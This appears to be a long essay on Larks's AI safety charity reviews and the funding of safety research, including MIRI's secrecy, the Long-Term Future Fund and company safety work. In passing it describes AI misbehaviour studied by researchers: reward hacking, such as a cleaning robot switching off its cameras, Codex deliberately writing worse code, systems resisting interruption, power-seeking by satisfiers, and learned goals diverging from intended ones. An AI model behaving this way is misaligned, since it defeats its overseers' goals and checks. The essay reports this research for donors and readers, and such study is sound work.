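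FHI had a full entry again in 2018, but it did not answer Larks's questions about donations that year or the next. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded it $13.4 million over three years, with an explanation that Larks thought too short to help other donors. In 2021 FHI could not share any financial information because Oxford had barred it from fundraising. Larks did not know why, and donors could not tell whether the ban was a minor administrative matter or a sign of serious trouble. Larks guessed that FHI's budget was fairly large and understood that it had enough money to last until fundraising resumed, probably in the new year. Larks reviewed seven pieces of FHI's research and called one excellent, but could not compare the research with its cost.

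### MIRI keeps its research private

MIRI shared its finances with Larks but stopped sharing most of its research. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), by its executive director, Nate Soares, explained that the organization had recently decided to keep new results internal by default. It would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares described much of the new research as "deconfusion", which means replacing muddled ideas about advanced AI with concepts clear enough to reason with. MIRI worried that such insights could also help people build more capable AI. Its researchers found it easier to think freely if they could share an idea with each other before considering its dangers. MIRI also wanted to spend its time on new results instead of explaining half-formed ones to outsiders.

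That last reason applies to harmless research too. If a charity hides only its dangerous results, donors can still judge the rest. MIRI's policy left them with very little to judge, and Larks found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018 apart from a few essays and posts. Larks had expected some secret projects alongside a public program, because MIRI (2017) had presented the new research as an addition to its existing work on agent foundations. Larks did know of at least one result from before this policy, in 2010, that MIRI had withheld for similar reasons. As far as Larks knew, MIRI had never released it and might have forgotten it.

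Donors had little time to think about the change. Four days after Soares's announcement, MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) drew attention to the policy and opened the annual fundraiser. In its fundraising post, MIRI pointed to some recent public work but described those results as relatively small compared with two papers it was about to release. One of the two, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines how training might produce an AI system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Larks thought the paper was excellent.

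### The donor's dilemma

Larks accepted that secrecy might be necessary, especially for an organization like MIRI. If donors refuse to fund secret research, they give researchers a financial reason to release results that could help someone build dangerous AI. Researchers might also avoid useful topics whose results they could not safely publish.

But if donors fund secret research, anyone can ask for money by claiming that their work is too important and too dangerous to show. Larks listed less flattering reasons a group might publish nothing: it had failed to produce anything worth publishing, it enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets, or it was hiding misconduct. Larks did not accuse MIRI of any of these. In 2019 Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but that talented teams had often spent years in isolation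 on something pointless.

A simple example shows how much secrecy can hide. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 70% chance that a research team is productive. In an ordinary year, a productive team has a 90% chance of publishing something good, and an unproductive team has a 20% chance. If a year passes with no good publication, the donor's estimate should fall to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.23.$$

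If a team has decided to publish nothing whether or not its research succeeds, its silence is not evidence about its productivity. A 70% estimate that the team is productive should stay at 70% however many years it publishes nothing. The estimate should perhaps start lower, because an unproductive team has more to gain from secrecy. If unproductive teams were twice as likely as productive ones to adopt this policy, learning of the policy should reduce the estimate from 70% to about 54%.

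Larks also worried that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive and put off newcomers. A commenter on the 2019 edition found it funny that Larks feared both that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding the field's best. A donor who can't see the research can reasonably have both fears, because either could be true and either would be bad.

The same commenter thought that outsiders had lost little. Few people had studied MIRI's earlier papers closely, and some of those who did could not see why the approach would succeed. The point about feedback is fair, but published work had also helped funders. Open Philanthropy's large 2017 grant had depended heavily on *Logical Induction*. In 2019 Larks suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's intellectual isolation. Larks thought that two academic critiques of MIRI's decision theory were mostly mistaken, but that they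 did show MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the philosophy they were criticizing.

A researcher whose work MIRI funded suggested judging an organization by its public output even if it keeps other results private. The researcher compared private work to management overhead, which also uses donors' money without directly producing anything they can see. The rule is consistent but harsh on MIRI, because it gives no credit for private research. In 2019, MIRI spent $6 million and Larks reviewed two pieces in its entry, or $3 million per piece. CHAI spent $2 million and had six pieces, or about $333,000 each. To match CHAI on this crude measure, MIRI's private research would have had to be worth another 16 pieces.

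### Trust, insiders and leaks

In 2018 Larks considered several ways out of the dilemma, one of which was to fund secret research only if the people doing it had impeccable morals and followed principles that donors understood and trusted. Larks did not think MIRI met this standard, and thought the same of many other organizations. Even completely honest researchers can overrate their own ideas, and secrecy leaves fewer people able to tell them so.

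Larks also suggested that major donors could read the secret research and decide whether it deserved support. If the organization wanted small donations too, these insiders could publicly vouch for it. This is the most practical of Larks's suggestions, since someone outside the organization checks the work without releasing it to everyone. But Larks had seen no sign that MIRI was doing this. Small donors would also have to rely on a few people who might be close to the researchers and could not fully explain their verdict. Larks's readers had to rely on Larks in a similar way in 2021, when Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund because its private disclosures made up for weak public ones.

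Larks also wondered whether donors could hope that MIRI's staff would leak evidence of wrongdoing but keep dangerous results secret. Staff would have to judge correctly what was safe to reveal, and they couldn't take back a leak. Leaks would also do little about the more ordinary risk that the research was going badly, because slow progress isn't wrongdoing and a conscientious employee would have no reason to leak it.

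The commenter who thought outsiders had lost little made the more modest proposal that MIRI write up a few clear results every few years. These would show donors that its researchers could still do good work. They would reveal much less about the rest of the research, because MIRI would choose which results to release.

### The research disappoints

In 2019, MIRI told donors that progress on its private work had been slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight, reasoning that differences between organizations' accounts of themselves mostly reflect how optimistic or pushy they are. That is a good reason to discount boasting, but this admission deserved more attention than a claim of success would have, because a charity has little to gain from telling donors that its work is going slowly.

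A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the research directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as MIRI's main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected and announced that MIRI was scaling the work back. Most of MIRI's engineering staff had left by the end of 2021.

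So one of Larks's unflattering explanations, that MIRI had little worth publishing, may have been partly right. Ambitious research often fails, and MIRI reported the failure itself, so the outcome is not evidence of bad faith. But from 2018 to 2020 MIRI spent about $17 million on all its work, and outsiders had almost nothing except its own brief reports to judge the main program's progress by. Publishing more would have let donors form their own view, even if it might not have ended the program sooner.

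Larks's opinion of MIRI changed little, because Larks had never given the secret program much credit. Refusing to donate had probably put little pressure on MIRI, which didn't need the money. It held no fundraiser in the winter of 2020, and a year later it had about $30 million in cash and pledges, partly from large cryptocurrency gifts. Donors are most likely to push a charity into releasing harmful results when it needs their money, so this danger was smaller for MIRI.

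MIRI kept nondisclosure as its default after the program failed, and in 2021 Larks still found the organization very difficult to evaluate. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy and communications its top focus. Donors can see much more of that work, though its effects are hard to measure.

### What readers could know about Larks

Readers also had to rely on what Larks disclosed. Larks sent draft entries to ten organizations in 2018 and to at least 22 in 2021. The organizations could correct mistakes before donors read the entries, but they could also argue for more favorable ones, and readers usually could not tell what had changed as a result.

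In the 2019 edition, Larks made a useful exception by disclosing that an organization had suggested a point. After discussing the critiques of MIRI's decision theory, Larks wrote that MIRI had suggested mentioning that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted one of its papers, as evidence that mainstream philosophers took its work seriously. Larks could easily have marked other suggestions in the same way.

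Organizations also worried about what Larks would reveal. When Larks asked them in 2021 which other group they would most like to see funded, some would not name one. Larks later thought it would have been better to promise in advance to publish only the combined results.

Conflicts of interest were harder to handle. Larks had once criticized Open Philanthropy's staff for their personal ties to MIRI, and had listed friendships and past connections in earlier editions. In 2021 Larks reported having accumulated many conflicts, and said that another ethical obligation prevented disclosing some of them individually. Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organization in the review.

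A commenter objected that a warning about everyone is as uninformative as no warning. The commenter proposed grouping the organizations by whether Larks had no conflict of interest, a mild one, or a moderate to strong one. Readers would then know which entries to treat with caution, and Larks would not have to explain the conflicts.

Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and had written something very similar in an earlier draft. But the obligation made it difficult even to reveal that a conflict with a particular organization existed. Labeling only the organizations without conflicts would not have helped, because readers could have identified the others by elimination.

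If the obligation allowed Larks to tell anyone about the conflicts, an independent reader could have checked the affected entries, much as an insider could have been asked to vouch for MIRI's secret research. Without such a check, readers of the 2021 edition could compare Larks's opinion of a paper with the paper itself, but could not check whether a conflict had affected which papers Larks reviewed or where Larks decided to donate.

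## Independent researchers and the funds that pay them

Whether Larks read a paper closely depended partly on who had written it. In 2021 Larks warned that the "Other Research" section, which covered work from outside the listed organizations, left out a lot because Larks had focused on reading that would help donors choose between organizations. Larks said the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post technical ideas, also had much good work.

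The 2021 section included a podcast, a short story about how it feels to be a machine learning algorithm, and a report by the Secretary-General of the United Nations. It also included papers by people who did important work in the field but had no charity to represent them.

### Three researchers without an entry

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy published *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*. It proposes a mathematical theory of agents that learn, with guarantees such as a limit on how much worse an agent does than the best possible strategy. That year Larks named it as an example of research they had not had time to review, and said only that it seemed a worthy contribution.

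MIRI helped pay for Kosoy's research, so she was not fully independent. In the same edition, Larks stopped donating to MIRI, which had published almost nothing. Kosoy's public research agenda was a reason to judge MIRI a little less harshly, but a donor who read only MIRI's entry would not have known about it.

Alex Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, which had no entry. In 2018 Larks called one of Turner's posts excellent, but only in passing, in a review of a DeepMind paper. In 2021 Larks wrote a short paragraph on Turner's *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power*. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any good enough outcome. Some researchers hoped such agents would be less ambitious than agents that seek the best outcome, and therefore safer.

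Turner argued that agents that aren't trying to get the best result, only one that is good enough, would often seek power too. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If only one of the four outcomes is good enough, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the agent has to stay on in three cases out of four. Staying on keeps more outcomes within reach, so most goals favor it.

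John Wentworth was an independent researcher in the full sense. Larks reviewed his *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, which connects pursuing a goal with making the world easier to describe. Let $u(x)$ be how much an agent values outcome $x$, and build a model that gives valued outcomes a higher probability:

$$P(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The shortest code for $x$ under this model takes about

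$$-\log_2 P(x) = \log_2 Z - u(x)$$

bits. Since $Z$ is fixed, raising the expected value of $u$ by one shortens the expected description by one bit. Larks found the idea obvious after reading it and could no longer tell whether it had been obvious before.

Turner, Kosoy and Wentworth were outside the comparison for different reasons, but all three had received money from the Long-Term Future Fund by the end of 2021. The fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2019 and Kosoy $100,000 in 2020. Donors who wanted to support researchers like them could give to the fund, which had an entry in a later section on grantmakers.

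### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2021

The Centre for Effective Altruism set up the fund in 2017 so that small donors could pool their money and let specialists choose the recipients. Under its first manager, Nick Beckstead, most of the money went to established organizations. New managers took over in 2018. Larks doubted that they would change this, reasoning that Beckstead would already have found plenty of small projects to support if the fund had really been more willing than Open Philanthropy to do so.

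The new managers proved Larks too pessimistic. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), they gave $875,150 to 21 recipients in one round. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had arrived after applications closed, so the managers reopened applications for two weeks. Larks planned to donate to the fund that December.

Larks calculated that the fund granted about $4.96 million in 2021, up from $1.5 million in 2020. Larks estimated that 66% of the money went to AI-relevant work and 85% to grants Larks would have made, counting some grants in part. Larks would not have granted the remaining 15%, about $740,000, but none of the grants seemed significantly harmful to Larks.

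Larks was most enthusiastic about the grants for individual research, events and platforms, and was skeptical of paying people to study. The five largest grants, which made up a third of the total at $1.63 million, went to forecasting work by Philip Tetlock and colleagues ($572,000), EA Geneva ($310,000), BERI ($250,000) and two doctoral students ($250,000 each). So a donor who gave to the fund to support independent researchers was also funding much other work.

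In 2020, Larks complained that over a third of the grant money went to major organizations. Many donors could evaluate those organizations themselves, so Larks described such grants as a mild "tax" on donors who had hoped to fund smaller projects. One commenter did not mind, as long as a meaningful share still went to projects they would never have heard of.

Larks also had direct evidence about what extra money would buy. The managers showed Larks the applications they had narrowly rejected in their May round, and Larks would have been happy to fund some of them. This is better evidence than an average of past papers per dollar, which is what Larks had for most research groups. But readers could not see the applications, and Larks knew two of the four managers reasonably well.

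### Anonymous grants and an outdated website

One of Larks's two complaints about what the fund told donors was that it had begun to let people apply anonymously, after a single anonymous grant to a doctoral student in 2020. Larks understood why applicants might want privacy, but thought the policy made it harder for donors to oversee the fund.

Few grantees avoided publicity. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *December 2021* that two of the 34 recipients in the second half of the year had asked for no public report. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a former manager still defended ending compulsory reporting because the change had probably brought in better applications. That may be right, but only the managers can compare the applications they gained with those they would have received anyway.

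Larks was more concerned about carelessness. On December 20, 2021, the fund's website listed nothing after April, although the fund had completed two more rounds. The total for grants "to date" was about eight months old and left out 55 grants worth roughly $3.5 million, or about 70% of the year's money. The site also did not list several temporary managers. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues admitted in *July 2021* that their report on that summer's grants was "substantially delayed".

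Larks had excused such lapses when the managers were unpaid volunteers, but expected better now that they could be paid. The managers still had little time for the job, usually 3 to 10 hours a week according to the former manager, and EA Funds, which ran the fund, had only one full-time employee. Updating a total on a website is quick, though, even if a donor could reasonably prefer that the managers spend their hours on applications.

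### What happened to the earlier grants

Nuño Sempere, an independent evaluator, checked how the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 had turned out. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) rates 23 grants by comparing their results with what the fund could have expected when it made them.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
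| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might be right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes.

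The success rate is 48% if all six grants with little information failed, and 74% if all of them succeeded. Sempere had relied mainly on quick searches of Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and at first was inclined to count a lack of information as failure. After contacting some grantees, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Independent researchers have no employer to keep a list of their papers, so a brief search probably underrates them more than it would CHAI or FHI.

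Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view (about 8 by his own figures). He rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more widely, which nobody had measured.

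Sempere kept the other assessments private because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the review was wrong. A negative paragraph about someone's first grant could affect that person's career, a problem Larks mostly avoided by writing about institutions such as CSER. Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

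Later that month, Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, estimated that the retrospective contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones. Two wrong ratings could raise or lower the success rate by nine percentage points.

Larks called the retrospective excellent and read it as quite positive for the fund. It shows that many small, speculative grants led to something. But the ratings compare each grant with expectations, so a cheap project with modest aims could score higher than a valuable one that fell short of an ambitious plan. A donor can't use them to judge whether $35,000 for a typical grantee was better value than $35,000 for CHAI. Commenters also pointed out that the fund had changed a lot since 2018.

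Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which supports Larks's preference for track records. This suggests people should do unpaid work to show their ability before seeking funding, though Sempere noted that this has drawbacks. An obvious one is that it favors people who can afford to work for free.

### Whom would the organizations fund?

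When Larks asked organizations in 2021 which other group they would most like to see funded, the Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer. The second most common was general advice to fund something that seemed short of money. Larks did not publish the number of votes.

Larks conceded that the question favored well-known groups and had probably drawn more answers from organizations with closer ties to Larks, so the replies may have come disproportionately from one social circle. Some organizations may also have hoped for a grant from the fund.

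Larks thought this last motive was weak, because any one organization could expect only a small share of an extra donation. BERI, for example, received about 5% of the fund's grants in 2021. If it expected the same share again, an extra $1,000 for the fund would bring it $50. Another explanation for the result is that a fund is easy to recommend, because a research group can do so without praising a rival or judging its work.

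Even so, the vote is a reason to think well of the fund's managers, since the organizations had probably seen more of the managers' decisions than most donors had. It is weaker evidence about the independent researchers the fund supported, because Larks did not ask the organizations about them.

### A review of organizations that ended with a fund

Larks gave only to the fund that year, mainly because it supported individual safety researchers. Wentworth had suggested in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide reviewed in "Other Research", that the fund was crucial to making independent research a realistic career. Larks agreed, and wanted the fund to have more money than it needed so that skilled people could rely on its grants for a career.

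This seems to contradict Larks's dislike of charities with large reserves. But a research institute can hold a year's salaries in the bank, while someone living on a six-month grant usually can't. A reserve held by the fund can benefit many researchers, and the managers can still stop paying anyone whose work disappoints. However, a fund with plenty of money has less need to persuade its donors, and this one was already slow to tell them what it was doing.

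The decision also changed the purpose of the rest of the review, because Larks had compared research organizations in detail and then given to none of them, partly because many of the best were inside companies or already had enough money. Larks instead relied on fund managers, whose choices readers could not fully check, to give the money to people whose work Larks had read less thoroughly. This was a reasonable response to the state of the field, and it fits the case for judging people rather than organizations, but it required much more trust than Larks's earlier choices had.

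One commenter asked which research organization Larks would pick if donors could not choose the fund or BERI, and thought the answer would help larger funders and the fund itself. This was a good request because Larks's reasons for passing over the research groups were mostly about small donors. A foundation that could pay for a whole new team would still have wanted to know which group Larks rated highest. The commenter also suggested ranking all 23 research organizations by comparing them in pairs. An efficient sort would take at most about 84 comparisons, instead of the 253 needed to check every pair.

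Giving through the fund also did less to diversify funding decisions than it might have. In 2017 Larks did not want the field to depend on the judgment of Beckstead, who then worked for both Open Philanthropy and the fund. According to *EA Funds organisational update Open Philanthropy matching*, the fund's later chair, Asya Bergal, also worked for both, and Open Philanthropy came to supply a substantial part of the fund's budget.

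### Grants to individuals in 2025 and 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after its managers decided to step back. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that donors had trusted those managers in particular to spend the money well. Some of them planned to continue making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000 each.

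EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Individuals can apply, and grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000. But the launch post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, emphasizes new organizations more, arguing that the field has many training programs and too few organizations that can employ the people they train. Larks had hoped the old fund would let people make a career of independent research, but the new one is mainly meant to help people start organizations. The new fund began with about $1 million, enough for 23 grants of the old fund's average size.

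Manifund, a funding website, gives individual experts a budget to spend as they choose. Its page *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants totaling $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026. About half were for $5,000 or less, but these made up only 9% of the money.

Some of the grants are close to what Larks wanted for independent researchers. Joel Becker gave $32,000 for someone's three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. Becker and Austin Chen gave about $21,000 for the researcher thebes to experiment with AI models. Ryan Kidd paid $900 for a student to present interpretability work at a conference. He also paid about $1,000 to someone who had already presented a poster, an example of the payment for finished work that Larks proposed in 2018.

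The largest sums still went to organizations. Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of highly advanced AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Forethought, Lyptus Research, Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research together received 38% of the money. The regrantors also know many of the people they fund. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000 to Lightcone, disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects. Larks had worried about this kind of closeness, but here donors can at least see who made each decision and often read the reason for it.

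Donors can learn much less about grants' results than about the grants themselves. Manifund's index lists each grant's date, regrantor, project and amount, but not its results. The Long-Term Future Fund published descriptions of most grants, but in the discussion of its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a manager guessed that the team made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for only 5 to 20% of grants. The manager also had no good breakdown of spending by cause, though Larks had worked out at least a rough one for 2021.

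The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports with an assessment of impact, the first before the end of 2026. It will leave some sensitive grants out of its public database but include them in the totals. Giving What We Can lists the fund as an option for donors on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page, but has not evaluated the fund yet and so does not recommend it.

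## Safety research inside AI companies

By 2018 Larks was reviewing papers from companies building AI alongside those of the charities, even though the reviews were for donors, who could do almost nothing to support company research. Such a company could offer a researcher a permanent salary, experienced colleagues and access to its models, while a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund could keep the same person in the field for a few months.

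The first edition had little on companies. Larks gave a few lines to OpenAI, then a nonprofit about a year old, and noted that its backers had apparently pledged $1 billion. A $5,000 gift would have been 0.0005% of that sum, but about 0.3% of MIRI's 2016 spending. Larks doubted that small donations were best spent on OpenAI, but hoped to write more about it if readers found the review useful enough to repeat. OpenAI got a full entry in 2018.

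### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

The paper that Larks considered arguably the best of 2016 came from researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and several other places. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on, and used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate them:

- **Side effects:** The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
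- **Reward hacking:** If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight:** People can't check everything the robot does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** The robot should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** Habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

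Larks was inconsistent about who deserved credit for the paper. Larks cited it as an example of OpenAI's good work in the few lines on OpenAI, but later in the same post wrote that none of the organizations under review had published it. Paul Christiano, one of its authors, had joined OpenAI after writing it. Larks also noted that FLI had paid for some of Christiano's work, so donations had helped the paper a little, though no donor could have picked it out in advance.

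*Concrete Problems* still helped Larks judge charities. MIRI published its own overview of research problems that year, and Larks placed it about midway between *Concrete Problems* and an older MIRI paper. The new overview had more on the risk of extinction than *Concrete Problems* and more on machine learning than the older paper.

In 2017 Larks found about 95 papers on the problems the authors had listed, but was unsure how many of them the list had inspired. In one paper, an AI system could explore while learning from an expert, as long as it didn't stray too far from what the expert would do. Larks thought this was largely an extension of earlier work on self-driving cars, even though it seems to address the safe exploration problem. Larks also worried that making existing systems safer without addressing the larger dangers would probably speed up the arrival of unsafe AI.

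### What the company entries were for

In 2018 Larks wrote full entries for OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, a London company that Google owned. Larks ended each entry by saying that small donors would find it hard to support the work, but that the company could be an excellent place to apply for a job. None of the entries included a budget for safety research, so Larks could not compare the companies' output with its cost.

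The company entries helped donors judge whether someone else would do a charity's work anyway. In 2018, for example, CHAI researchers used an Atari game to test a method for inferring goals from behavior. That year, DeepMind researchers working with OpenAI also used Atari games to test a method that combined human demonstrations with human judgments of an AI system's behavior. The papers differed, but a donor who read both entries could see that companies were interested in this kind of research. The company entries included nothing like most of MIRI's mathematics, which supported Larks's view that it was hard to replace.

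At times, Larks also held company research to the same standard as the charities' research. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, one of the 2018 papers that Larks called excellent, presents a set of simple computer environments for testing whether an AI system behaves safely. Some test whether a system resists interruption or exploits a flaw in its reward. Larks hoped that a machine learning paper without a section on these tests would one day look odd. But among the papers that cited *AI Safety Gridworlds* over the following year, Larks found only one that had used the environments.

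In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Larks thought the promise was very sensible. Three years later, in CSER's entry, Larks reviewed a paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, who argued that keeping it might break European competition law. The risk was highest if OpenAI acted late in a race between market leaders, when the promise would matter most.

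The career advice was less informative. Larks ended the OpenAI entry with the same two sentences in 2018, 2020 and 2021, although most of OpenAI's safety team left in between. Larks reported the departures in the 2021 entry, but not how large the new team was or how much freedom its members had.

### Safety or capabilities?

Papers from AI companies often contributed to safety research and also made AI systems more useful. Larks gave safety research less credit when it also made systems more useful, but valued capabilities research more if it steered other researchers toward kinds of AI that are easier to make safe.

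OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, was hard to classify. The researchers took a language model trained on a huge amount of text and trained it further on public code. They gave it descriptions of 164 short programs to write and ran automatic tests on the results. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on its first try, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, solved none. A version of Codex became the basis for GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant.

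In an alignment experiment from the same paper, researchers showed Codex examples of code with subtle bugs. It then wrote worse code than it was able to, even when they asked for correct code, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Codex had learned to continue a document in the same style rather than to help the person writing it. Larks saw this as the paper's safety lesson but still tagged the paper #Capabilities.

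That was a fair description of the paper, but with only one tag, people searching for alignment work would not have found the experiment. The experiment also depended on the capabilities work, because a weaker model would have written bad code whatever the researchers showed it, and they could not have measured a gap between what it could do and what it did.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI and DeepMind paper that was possibly Larks's favorite of 2017, is a harder case. The researchers showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behavior and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict the answers, then trained the first system to earn high scores from that model. In 2020 Larks reviewed a later OpenAI paper, tagged #ValueLearning, that used this approach to write summaries, which people on average preferred to human-written ones.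 Companies later used the method to turn language models into chat assistants, including ChatGPT.

Supporters of this research can argue that people need some way to tell AI systems what they want, and that companies were willing to adopt this one. Critics can reply that the method made powerful models much easier to sell and so drew more money into building stronger ones. How much credit the 2017 paper deserves depends on how soon companies would have found another way to make their models useful. A reviewer could not have known that in 2017, and it is still hard to estimate.

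Larks also reviewed some papers that were plainly about capabilities, which helped readers follow the technology. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest AI projects had been doubling every three to four months, which Larks thought mattered for predicting when advanced AI would arrive. Charities also used such results, and in 2021 Larks reviewed an FHI researcher's attempt to predict the performance of future language models from that of GPT-3 and its predecessors.

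### The departures of December 2020

Most of OpenAI's safety team left in December 2020, according to Larks. Many of them, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, founded Anthropic, while Christiano founded ARC. Officially, the two exits were unrelated and nothing was wrong at OpenAI. Larks did not fully believe this, wondered why the people who left could not have done the same safety work at OpenAI, and noted that OpenAI did not seem to have replacements ready.

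OpenAI's 2021 entry still contained three pieces of research, one of them excellent in Larks's view. But each had at least one author who had left:

| Work in OpenAI's 2021 entry | Date | Author who left | New organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on AI debate | December 2020 | Paul Christiano | ARC |
| *Curve Circuits* | January 2021 | Chris Olah | Anthropic |
| Codex paper | July 2021 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic |

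All three papers also had authors who stayed. Even so, the entry was a better guide to what OpenAI's safety researchers had done in 2020 than to what the remaining ones would do in 2022. Papers appear months after the work, so an organization can look productive for a year after its best people leave.

Anthropic's first paper, on training a language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, missed the 2021 cutoff by a day, so Anthropic's own research never appeared in the series. Larks did review a paper by Jack Clark of Anthropic and a CSER researcher on how governments could monitor AI, but placed it in CSER's entry.

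Larks could reasonably have credited Anthropic with its founders' earlier work, as he did with GovAI after it left FHI. Anthropic's founders had also moved as a group, and their research continued. In his review of *Curve Circuits*, Larks wondered whether individual neurons would be as easy to understand in a language model. A commenter replied that the researchers had released their first paper on this the day before. They could not quite interpret single neurons, but had worked out what some other parts of the model were doing.

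Other work also moved between employers. Rohin Shah's newsletter was in CHAI's entry in 2018 and in DeepMind's in 2021. Jan Leike left DeepMind in June 2020 and later joined OpenAI. After others left OpenAI, Larks named Leike as the main reason for reassurance about its safety team. In May 2024 Leike left for Anthropic, complaining that safety had come second to products at OpenAI, and OpenAI disbanded the team he had led.

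Checking which authors still work at a company helps a reader predict what it will produce next. The company's older papers are still useful evidence of what its computers and models make possible, but they are weaker evidence of how its leaders treat safety researchers. People who leave may know more about that than any reviewer.

### How much of the best work was in companies?

In the conclusion of the 2021 review, Larks wrote that companies were doing more and more of the best work. Larks was pleased, because many of the AI researchers that safety work needed to persuade were at companies, but this left donors with little to do.

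The reviews themselves do not show a growing share:

| | Pieces reviewed, 2018 | Called excellent | Pieces reviewed, 2021 | Called excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepMind | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Google Brain | 3 | 0 | No entry | – |
| Anthropic | Not yet founded | – | 0 | – |
| Total | 16 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Of the seven papers Larks rated excellent in 2018, three came from companies, compared with one of five in 2021. Another of the 2021 papers had DeepMind authors, but Larks credited it to FHI. These numbers are too small to show a trend, and Larks did not review everything. Larks may still have been right about the field, but counting entries could not confirm it.

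DeepMind's 2021 entry was probably the most misleading. Its three papers were about agents that learn to play many games, filters for offensive language, and theories of justice. A year later, Thomas and Eli admitted they knew little about DeepMind's current alignment work. A member of DeepMind's safety team replied that its two alignment teams had worked on several of the topics in Thomas and Eli's overview since late 2020. The team member also warned that the examples were the work of particular people and might not reflect the views of DeepMind or even of its safety team.

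In 2020 Larks reported that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel had found OpenAI to have the third-highest number of citations in technical AI safety for 2016 to 2020. The two had compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of papers on the safety of AI that could transform society, by asking safety organizations for papers and checking the references in review articles. They told a reader that small safety organizations were more likely than large ones to answer their emails, and that the compilers had no good way to track researchers without an employer. The database may therefore have missed some company papers. But papers on methods that product developers also use tend to get more citations, so a high count doesn't mean that a paper did much for safety.

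*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and six American universities. It classified 1,178 of the papers, or 12%, as work on safety or reliability. Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. The sample leaves out charities and independent researchers, so it does not show what fraction of all safety research companies produce. But companies had become prominent enough by 2025 that Arb Research opened its review of the field with them.

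### Grading companies instead of papers

As AI companies became more important, some reviewers began to grade their overall conduct. The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from FLI, which Larks had reviewed as a charity. FLI collects public evidence and surveys the companies. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder, has served on the panel.

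The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used the American grading scale, on which an A is worth four points.

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
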